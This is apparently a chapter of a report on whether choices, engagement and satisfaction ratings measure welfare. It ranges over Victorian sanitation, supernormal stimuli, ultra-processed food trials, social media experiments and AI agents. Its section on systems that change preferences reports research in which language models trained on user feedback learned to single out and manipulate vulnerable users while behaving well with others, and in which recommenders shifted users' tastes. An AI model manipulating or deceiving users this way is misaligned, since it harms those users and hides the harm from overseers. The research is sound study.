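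*The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900* (Chapman, 2017) estimates that this spending explains 22 to 25 percent of the fall in mortality, based on a direct comparison that allows for general trends over time. This is probably too low, because unhealthy towns had more reason to invest, which makes investment look less effective. The estimate rose to between 54 and 60 percent when Chapman used each town's infrastructure in the previous decade to predict its current level. That method assumes that older infrastructure affected later deaths only through current infrastructure. Better food and the decline of scarlet fever probably account for part of the remainder.

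### What the case supports about AI

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply this history to AI in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). They argue that automation raises wages only if it creates new tasks for people or leads to enough hiring elsewhere in the economy, and that workers are unlikely to benefit much if they cannot press for a share of the gains. The handloom weavers are their main example. They warn that AI could likewise raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse.

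Crafts thinks economists looking for a precedent for AI "must look elsewhere". Britain had no sudden surge in productivity, and steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to its growth before 1830. Steam's largest contribution came after 1850, when wages were already keeping up with output. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best.

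These objections weaken the claim that fast technical progress caused a large fall in labour's share. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument about displaced workers holds up better, since Crafts agrees that mechanization devastated the weavers. Life expectancy also stagnated for a long time, whichever wage series is right.

Early industrial Britain is better evidence of a change of regime than of Goodhart's law. Output and some parts of welfare diverged for decades, then rose together again. But nobody calculated Britain's GDP at the time, and no government tried to maximize it. Firms pursued profit, and growth in output was a by-product. Britain is also a single case, and the American evidence on height adds only a partial second one.

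Change could also come much faster. Output per worker in Britain took 60 years to rise by about 40 percent. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would grow that much in about 15 months. Investment might then catch up sooner than it did in Britain, because faster growth also provides more to invest. Voters, courts and town councils seem less likely to speed up in proportion. At that growth rate, the economy would grow more than a thousandfold during a 28-year delay like the one with sanitation.

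Allen's explanation for the recovery also depends on machines needing people to run them. In his model, capital cannot easily replace labour, so each addition to the capital stock made workers more valuable. If AI becomes a close substitute for labour, more investment could make workers less valuable, and workers who had lost their bargaining power would find it harder to win reforms like those that helped Victorian Britain.

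## Evolved tastes in engineered environments

Higher incomes improve people's lives only if the things they buy and do are good for them. People choose partly by taste, which is itself a proxy for what is good for them. Human tastes evolved in environments where sweetness signaled nutrition and other people's attention signaled standing in the group. Companies can now supply both in amounts and forms that those environments never contained.

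Sweet food was scarce for most of human history, so people who ate as much of it as they could find got calories they needed. But extra sugar eventually becomes harmful, and the desire for it fades much more slowly than the benefit. This is extremal Goodhart, since sugar became abundant largely because producers worked to supply what people wanted. Artificial sweeteners cause a different failure, because they separate sweetness from calories even at ordinary levels of sweetness.

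In small early human groups, attention usually came from people who knew each other and could help. Ten thousand likes from strangers may feel like the same kind of success without bringing any help. This account is plausible but harder to test than the one about sugar, because nobody can measure what attention was worth in those groups.

### Giant eggs and beer bottles

The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied supernormal stimuli, which are artificial objects that animals respond to more strongly than to the natural ones they imitate. He described oystercatchers that could choose between an egg of their own species, a gull's larger egg and a model twice as long as the gull's egg, and mostly chose the model. His pupil Gerard Baerends took about 200 fake eggs to a gull colony on a Dutch island. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls responded mainly to size and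 shape, and much less to colour or markings.

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* cites 1950 work in which Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a very long, thin model of the beak than at a normal one. Chicks also pecked more at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a parent's beak. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod looked like a beak seen by a crouching chick, but later experiments gave this explanation little support.

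Tinbergen's results on beak colour were less clear-cut than his later accounts of them. When ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated his original procedure in *Tinbergen revisited*, chicks pecked more at black spots than at red ones, as Tinbergen's had. When the team showed every colour equally often, chicks tended to prefer red, according to a news report that Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan* appears to quote.

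In the 1980s the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how they placed four bottles on open ground and saw six males mount them. None left until the researchers removed it. Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and dimpled. The bottles were the same colour, with similar bumps near the base, but were bigger. The test shows that the bottles strongly attracted males, but not whether males preferred them to females, because it offered only bottles.

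A rule such as "choose the larger egg" works well for a bird across the range of eggs it normally meets. If giant eggs never appeared in the nest, there was no selection pressure for an upper limit. The bottles attracted beetles by accident, but companies test products on customers and keep the ones that sell, so they could find supernormal stimuli for people without knowing why they work.

### Hall's trial of ultra-processed food

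Food provides some of the best human evidence, because researchers can control everything a person eats for weeks. Ultra-processed foods, such as sugary cereals, crisps and canned ravioli, are industrial products made mostly from refined ingredients and additives. For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) admitted 20 adults to a research hospital for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served twice as many calories as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. They matched the food offered on the two diets, though not perfectly, for calories, carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, salt and fibre.

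People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. Price, advertising and convenience can't explain the difference, because participants did not buy or prepare any of the food.

But participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. A supernormal taste should make food more attractive, so this suggests that the extra eating had more to do with when people stopped than with taste. They ate the ultra-processed meals about 17 kcal a minute faster. The solid food in those meals also had about 85 percent more calories per gram. Hall's team had matched the meals for overall energy density only by counting drinks, which contained added fibre and do little to fill people up.

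Protein may also have contributed. The ultra-processed diet had slightly less protein per calorie, and people ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets. Hall and colleagues calculated that if people kept eating until they had enough protein, this could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

### Later trials and the sceptics

*A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) examines later trials led by Hamano, Preston, Dicken, Macena and Jardim. Dicken's trial, UPDATE, provided two diets that both followed British nutritional advice (*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*). *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which young adults ate from a buffet after two weeks on each diet.

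| Trial | Participants | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamano, 2024 | 9 men | 1 week per diet | Ate more and gained more weight on ultra-processed food |
| Preston, 2025 | 43 men | 3 weeks per diet | No difference in calories; weight fell only on unprocessed food |
| UPDATE, 2025 | 55 adults | 8 weeks per diet | Weight fell 1.05% on ultra-processed and 2.06% on minimally processed food |
| Macena, 2025 | 148 adults | 12 months | Little difference in weight or in the food people ate |
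| Emerging adulthood, 2025 | 27 people aged 18–25 | 2 weeks per diet | No overall difference at the buffet |
| Jardim, 2026 | 167 children | 9 months | No difference in body mass index |

The last two null results both have weaknesses. In the buffet study, participants aged 18 to 21 did eat more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet, but this was an exploratory comparison in a small sample. In Jardim's trial, 44 percent of the children dropped out, and the advice reduced intake by only about one ultra-processed item a day.

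Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that the trials don't establish ultra-processed food as a cause of obesity. They note that the American obesity rate rose from about 12 to almost 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet barely changed. But that share could stay constant while the foods became easier to overeat. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review that covers some of the same trials, finds that their results converge on harmful short-term effects.

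The sceptics also think the effect wears off. In Hall's trial, daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day. Rutigliani and colleagues extend this trend and calculate that the gap between the diets would have nearly closed within two more weeks. They assume constant intake on the unprocessed diet, but it also fell by about 8 kcal a day, though possibly by chance. Including that decline gives about three weeks. Both estimates depend on the trend continuing, and in the final week of each diet the gap was still 459 kcal a day.

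### Which property makes people eat more?

Hall designed a second trial to separate the possible causes. Participants ate four diets for a week each. One was minimally processed, and the other three were about 80 percent ultra-processed but differed in energy density and in the share of "hyper-palatable" foods, which combine fat with salt, fat with sugar, or carbohydrate with salt. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* explains that researchers can measure palatability by a food's composition, as in this trial, or by asking people how much they enjoy it. A food can therefore count as hyper-palatable even if nobody rates it as especially pleasant.

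The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day* (2025) reports Hall's interim results, in which people did not seem to overeat on an ultra-processed diet that matched the minimally processed one in energy density and hyper-palatable foods. The trial finished in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, but Hall's team was still analysing the data that October. Hall also pointed out that manufacturers dry food to make it last longer, which concentrates its calories. Some overeating could therefore be a side effect of extending shelf life.

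Van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, tested texture instead. In *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*, they report that 41 people ate 2,301 kcal a day on a diet with textures that slowed eating and 2,671 on one they could eat quickly. Both diets were about 95 percent ultra-processed, and the researchers matched them for energy density and for how much people liked them. Texture therefore changed intake by about 370 kcal a day with almost no change in processing. Two weeks on either diet left hormonal responses to a standard meal unchanged, which counts against the idea that such food quickly damages the body's fullness signals. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports an 11-day trial in which people did not later make up for eating less on the slower diet.

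Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2026), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the meals from Hall's first trial and suggest that the mixture of fat and carbohydrate matters. They score the mixture with a blend index:

blend index = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is carbohydrate's share of the calories from carbohydrate and fat. An equal mixture scores 1, an 80:20 mixture scores 0.4, and pure fat or pure carbohydrate scores 0. In earlier experiments, people found foods that mix the two evenly, such as croissants, more rewarding than cheese or pretzels with the same calories. The ultra-processed foods people ate at lunch averaged 0.65, compared with 0.43 for the unprocessed ones.

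These explanations are compatible, since one product can be dense, soft and evenly split between fat and carbohydrate. Processing itself may also have effects. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin*, reports on a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. That result is about metabolism after eating, so it does not explain why people eat more.

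### Feeds, generated video and AI companions

Social media feeds choose from existing material, usually by predicting what will hold each user's attention. Generated video removes that limit, because a company could vary a face, a voice or a plot, measure how long people watch and produce more of whatever works, much as Baerends varied his eggs. A companion chatbot imitates an attentive friend, but it is always available, never gets bored and may flatter its user. These are reasons to suspect that generated video and companion chatbots are supernormal stimuli, but confirming it requires experiments. Studies that pay people to leave social media can show whether a feed makes them better off, but not which of its features attract them.

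In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a team from MIT and OpenAI (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly during the trial. Because every group used ChatGPT, the team could not tell whether it caused either change.

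People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups gave weaker and more mixed results. Among people with similar daily use, those assigned either voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less dependent on the chatbot. These advantages shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent. The engaging voice itself led people to talk for longer, so if longer conversations did harm, comparing people with similar use would hide part of it.

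Short, assigned sessions with ChatGPT may reveal little about people who seek out a companion chatbot and keep it for years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so other changes in people's lives could explain the pattern. It also lost almost two-thirds of its participants, though the researchers corrected for this statistically.

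### Supernormal or simply better?

People prefer central heating to a campfire, and it really does keep them warmer. A strong response to an artificial product therefore does not make it a supernormal stimulus. Researchers would need to do three things to show that it is one:

1. Identify the cue that people respond to and the benefit it used to signal.
2. Strengthen the cue while holding the benefit fixed, and check that people respond more.
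3. Show that the stronger response leaves people worse off, for example by displacing something more valuable.

The giant egg is a clear case of a supernormal stimulus, because its size attracts a bird to sit on it and neglect its own eggs, even though it contains no chick. The evidence on food is less clear. The Wageningen trial raised intake by changing texture, and Hall's participants gained weight, but people in both trials liked the diets about equally. The trials are good evidence that appetite can fail in an engineered environment, but weaker evidence that the food has a supernormal taste.

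The evidence on chatbots is weaker still. Fang's participants spent 42 percent more time with the engaging voice than with text, but the instructions behind that voice changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so the extra time could reflect better conversation. A more informative trial would vary only the expressiveness of the voice, include a control group with no chatbot, and track everyone's friendships and mood for many months.

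### When people adapt or lose interest

Tastes can also guide people well in unfamiliar conditions. Brunstrom and colleagues found that people in Hall's trial ate 57 percent more solid food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took in fewer calories, partly because they chose so much fruit and vegetables. They propose that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, though the data can't confirm the motive. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another reanalysis of Hall's data, concludes that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

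Many people also use engaging products in moderation or give them up. Fang's participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the required minimum. About a quarter of the people who answered the second Character.AI survey had stopped using chatbots. Heavy use need not be harmful. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people deeply involved in online games had better social and psychological outcomes than lonely people who played casually.

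People, unlike beetles, can recognize a trap and change it. KUNC reports that Australian brewers switched to smooth bottles and the beetles lost interest. Hall still eats some ultra-processed treats but thinks of them as "recreational substances". This kind of learning works best when the product stays the same for a while. A company that tests new versions of a feed every week can replace the versions people have learned to ignore.

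## Choices and engagement as evidence of welfare

If evolved tastes can mislead people, their choices may be weaker evidence of what is good for them than economists usually assume. Using GDP or engagement to measure welfare relies on that evidence.

### From choice to welfare

Suppose a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear at the same price. According to the revealed preference argument, she prefers the apple and is therefore better off with it. If her choices are consistent, she will never take the pear when she could have the apple. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference.

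Consistency alone does not connect choices to welfare, since a moth flies into lamps quite consistently. The argument also needs three conditions:

- She understands her options, including what each will cost her later.
- Her preferences are stable, so she still wants the thing when she has to live with it.
- Nobody steers her choice, for instance by hiding the button that cancels a subscription.

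These conditions hold well enough for apples, which most shoppers have eaten many times. The argument is also practical, because no official has to decide what is good for the shopper.

### Discarding suspect choices

People often choose differently when only the circumstances change. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to keep choice as the basis of welfare economics anyway. Under their criterion, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the time of day, the default setting or the wording.

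Suppose Ana chooses an early night over two hours of videos in the morning, but chooses the videos in the evening, when the next one is already playing. The criterion then ranks neither option above the other. Analysts can rank more options if they discard choices made under flawed conditions. Bernheim and Rangel's example is American visitors to London who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that they wanted to be hit.

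Analysts need evidence that a person misunderstood the options before they discard that person's choice as evidence of welfare. If they discard choices merely because the results look unwise, they are no longer relying on choice. Ana's evening choice might well still count, because she knows what the videos are.

The repair becomes much weaker when an optimizer designs the conditions in which people choose. A company that tests thousands of layouts may find one that leads people to pick almost any option it wants. If analysts include choices from all the layouts, the criterion can rank very few options against each other. If the company shows everyone only the most effective layout, choices look consistent and the criterion ranks the company's favoured option first. Discarding the data from that layout doesn't help if people never choose under any other.

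Analysts then need choices people make outside the setting the company designed, such as plans made in advance or decisions made after a break. They could also measure well-being directly, but Bernheim argues that this has serious conceptual difficulties of its own.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which plans ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. It has four quantities:

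- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what the user could do instead of viewing one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user continues automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two stages. While the reflective self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. The expected value of a visit, S, and its expected length, T, are:

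- S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. With W = 1 and v = 2, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

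Engagement rises in every row after the starting point, but value rises only when the content holds the reflective self's interest. The platform can't use the length of visits to tell these cases apart. If it keeps increasing the content's moreishness, visits lengthen until they reach ten items and the value falls to zero. Beyond that point the user abruptly quits.

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value is 2 + p, so that it rises with moreishness. The result is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6.5 as visits lengthen from 5 to about 6.2 items, then falls as visits lengthen further, reaching zero at about 14.5 items.

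Visits can also get longer because the content takes longer to give people what they came for. If watching an instructional video takes time worth 1 to the user, two videos worth 3 each leave a net gain of 4, while ten videos worth 1.2 each leave a net gain of only 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can check whether its content meets these conditions by surveying users after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with visit length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.

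### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Experiments can compare what people choose with how they feel when they go without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked for the lowest payment each would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. They then paid a random group of those who would accept less than $102 to deactivate it.

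Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. People who left also knew less about the news. They might reasonably have wanted payment for losing news and contact with friends, even if their mood improved slightly.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the two groups differed only in the length of the break and the payment.

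An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

Phone records showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore measured the effect of leaving one platform, not of spending less time on a phone. It also included only people who would accept $25 a week to leave, and they may value these services less than others do.

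### Habit and self-control

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether people use social media more than they themselves would like. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The team randomly assigned two treatments:

- A bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly habit.
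- A limit function let people set daily caps that took effect the next day and that they usually could not override at once. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78 percent set caps that restricted their use. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

People with stable preferences and full self-control would have no reason to restrict their future choices. But participants in a study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song would have given up $4.20 on average to keep, for three weeks, a function that let them limit their own social media use. Using an economic model based partly on this result, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

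Participants varied widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a policy brief on the same experiment, also titled *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The team had guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so a limit button in a phone's settings would probably have less effect.

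### Apps that users would pay to remove

In Kleinberg's model, nobody expects to lose from a visit, because the reflective self can stay away. But staying away may become worse once everyone else has joined. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how students would value a deactivation by all participating students at their university, including themselves. To give the answers real consequences, they told students that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university.

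TikTok users needed an average of $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $6. If we treat the mass deactivation as equivalent to a campus without the app and set the value of that campus at zero, the averages imply:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone except the student uses it | −$79 | −$53 |

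A student who understands all this and has perfect self-control still keeps the app, because quitting while other students stay is the worst outcome. The experiments behind GDP-B cover only this case, so they would count TikTok as a $55 benefit to a student who wishes it did not exist.

General dislike of technology does not seem to explain the result, since students placed a large positive value on map apps in an identical experiment. But only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students on average put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at 45 percent. Only 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for a joint exit.

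In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using an app they wanted to disappear. A company can therefore raise engagement without improving its product, by making life harder for people who don't use it.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Another way to test engagement is to compare what a feed shows people with what they say they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about the tweets in random order.

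Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the service. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted in general and a misleading one for political tweets.

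Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen by engagement, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents. The researchers did not test whether either feed changed anyone's views for long.

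### Systems that change what people want

All these comparisons treat a person's preferences as fixed. A system that maximizes future clicks can also change those preferences so that the person clicks more readily. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the feedback loop in which recommendations influence behaviour and that behaviour becomes training data for the next recommendations.

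Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes shifted towards what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably. The team trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. They scored each by the users' preferences at the time and by the preferences those users had started with:

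| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalties | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The long-term recommender moved users towards the predictable tastes and then satisfied those tastes very well, but its recommendations were worthless by users' original standards. The recommender in the last row lost points for recommendations that would have suited users poorly under their original tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. Its high score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but the change reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which shifting tastes increased engagement, so it shows the incentive but not how strongly real platforms act on it.

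The 2024 paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, explains the incentive with an example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one a system shows him scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. Scoring every theory by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob had started as a believer, a system using the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories and never let him grow out of them.

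AI systems can also learn to manipulate only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2 percent of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the others. Average engagement across all users would show little sign of this manipulation.

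### When an AI agent does the shopping

When an AI agent buys something for someone, the purchase shows what the agent's training and instructions led it to pick. The person chose only to delegate, but national accounts still record the purchase as ordinary consumption.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels of products in a mock online store and had AI models shop there. A product's position on the page strongly affected sales, and different models favoured different positions. Small changes to a product's description could give its seller a much larger share of purchases. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft Research, agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones.

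Human shoppers also favour products at the top of the page, and neither experiment measured how much real buyers would lose. But different people's mistakes partly cancel out, whereas one model may shop for millions and make the same mistake for all of them. Sellers can also test descriptions on that model as often as they like, which makes its weaknesses easy to exploit.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalized systems might gradually shift what people want in commercially valuable directions while appearing to serve their wishes. If an agent did this, its purchases would match its user's preferences partly because it had shaped those preferences.

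Agents could also make purchases better evidence of welfare, because they can read every line of a contract and carry out plans that the user would abandon when tired. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a difficulty with such plans. Alice asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either abandon her earlier plan or override what she wants now. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might instead ease her worries about health until she is content to eat badly.

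Companies could test an agent by occasionally asking its users to choose from the same options themselves. If users often chose differently from the agent, that would show that its purchases are poor evidence of what they want, though users who have delegated for years may no longer know the products well enough to judge.

### Paternalism and the size of the harm

Anyone who overrides a choice has to replace it with another judgement, which may be worse. An official deciding how long adults should spend on Instagram knows little about their lives and may simply dislike Instagram. There is also no neutral formula to use instead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways for an AI system to serve people whose preferences change, and each one either rewarded unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

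The average harms measured so far are also small. The 2026 policy brief puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across 254 million American users, while estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. About 42 percent of participants in that experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse.

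This is a strong case against broad restrictions on adults, but a weaker defence of engagement as a measure of welfare. If self-control problems cause nearly a third of use, time spent overstates how much people want to use a service, even when it benefits them overall. Some of the large surplus estimates also come from asking people how much money they would accept to quit while everyone else stays, and the same question made TikTok look valuable to students who wanted it gone.

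Some remedies rely on people's own choices. A limit that someone sets in the morning restricts only that person. Students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok have a preference they can't act on through the app store. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest voluntary coordination as one response, along with taxes and restrictions on features that penalize non-users. A tax or a ban would still override the many students who want to keep the apps.

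The small average effects come from experiments between 2018 and 2020 in which people took breaks of a few weeks from these services. Short videos have since become far more common, and companies can now generate content for each user. Researchers could repeat the experiments with AI companions and generated feeds, but until they do, the earlier results are weak evidence about how much harm those products will do.

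## Satisfaction ratings under pressure

People's choices can be a misleading guide to their welfare, so an alternative is to ask them, through life satisfaction surveys or ratings of AI answers. Economic growth can push survey scores outside the range where they were validated, even if nobody targets them, while AI training optimizes ratings directly.

### Income and the ladder

The Gallup World Poll asks people to imagine a ladder on which step 0 is the worst possible life for them and step 10 is the best, and to say which step they stand on. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, analysed 1.5 million answers given between 2009 and 2019 in 158 countries. The average answer was 4.5 in low-income countries and 6.7 in high-income ones.

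Satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. If S is the present score, b the slope and m the multiple by which income rises, then:

predicted score = S + b × ln m

Oparina and colleagues compared people in the same country who were similar in age, education, health and a few other respects. They found a slope of about 0.4, meaning that satisfaction was about 0.3 points higher for each doubling of income. They note similar effects among Chinese twins and Swedish lottery winners, which suggests that money causes much of the difference. Comparing whole countries, without adjustments, gives a steeper slope of 0.75.

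Suppose income in a country with an average satisfaction rating of 6.7 rises to 10 times its current level, then to 100 times. Reaching those levels would take about 116 and 233 years at 2 percent annual growth, but only 9 and 18 years at 30 percent.

| Slope | Score after a tenfold rise | Score after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (growth has no effect) | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 (from individuals) | 7.6 | 8.5 |
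| 0.75 (from countries) | 8.4 | 10.2 |

The last prediction is impossible, because the ladder stops at 10. The line reaches 10 after an 80-fold rise if the slope is 0.75, and after a rise of about 3,800-fold if it is 0.4. The real curve must flatten before that, since the average can reach 10 only if everyone answers 10, and people already on the top step can't report improvement.

The survey gives little idea of where the bend would come, because only one respondent in a thousand had an income above $372,600, adjusted for prices and household size. A tenfold rise in income would take a household on $40,000 past that level.

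The zero slope in the table comes from a long dispute. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people compare their incomes with their neighbours' or with what they are used to, so growth that reaches everyone brings no lasting gain in happiness.

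Oparina and colleagues found that satisfaction rose with growth in low-income countries. In high-income countries they found no significant relation over time, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Veenhoven (2014) examined 199 national series of at least ten years and found that happiness rose in 133 of them. The average change across all 199 was a rise of 0.016 points a year, or about one point in 60 years.

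### Does happiness level off?

Reported well-being can level off because of how the question is asked rather than because people's lives have stopped improving. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. They asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had smiled a lot. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit when he used a phone app to ask 33,391 working adults to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

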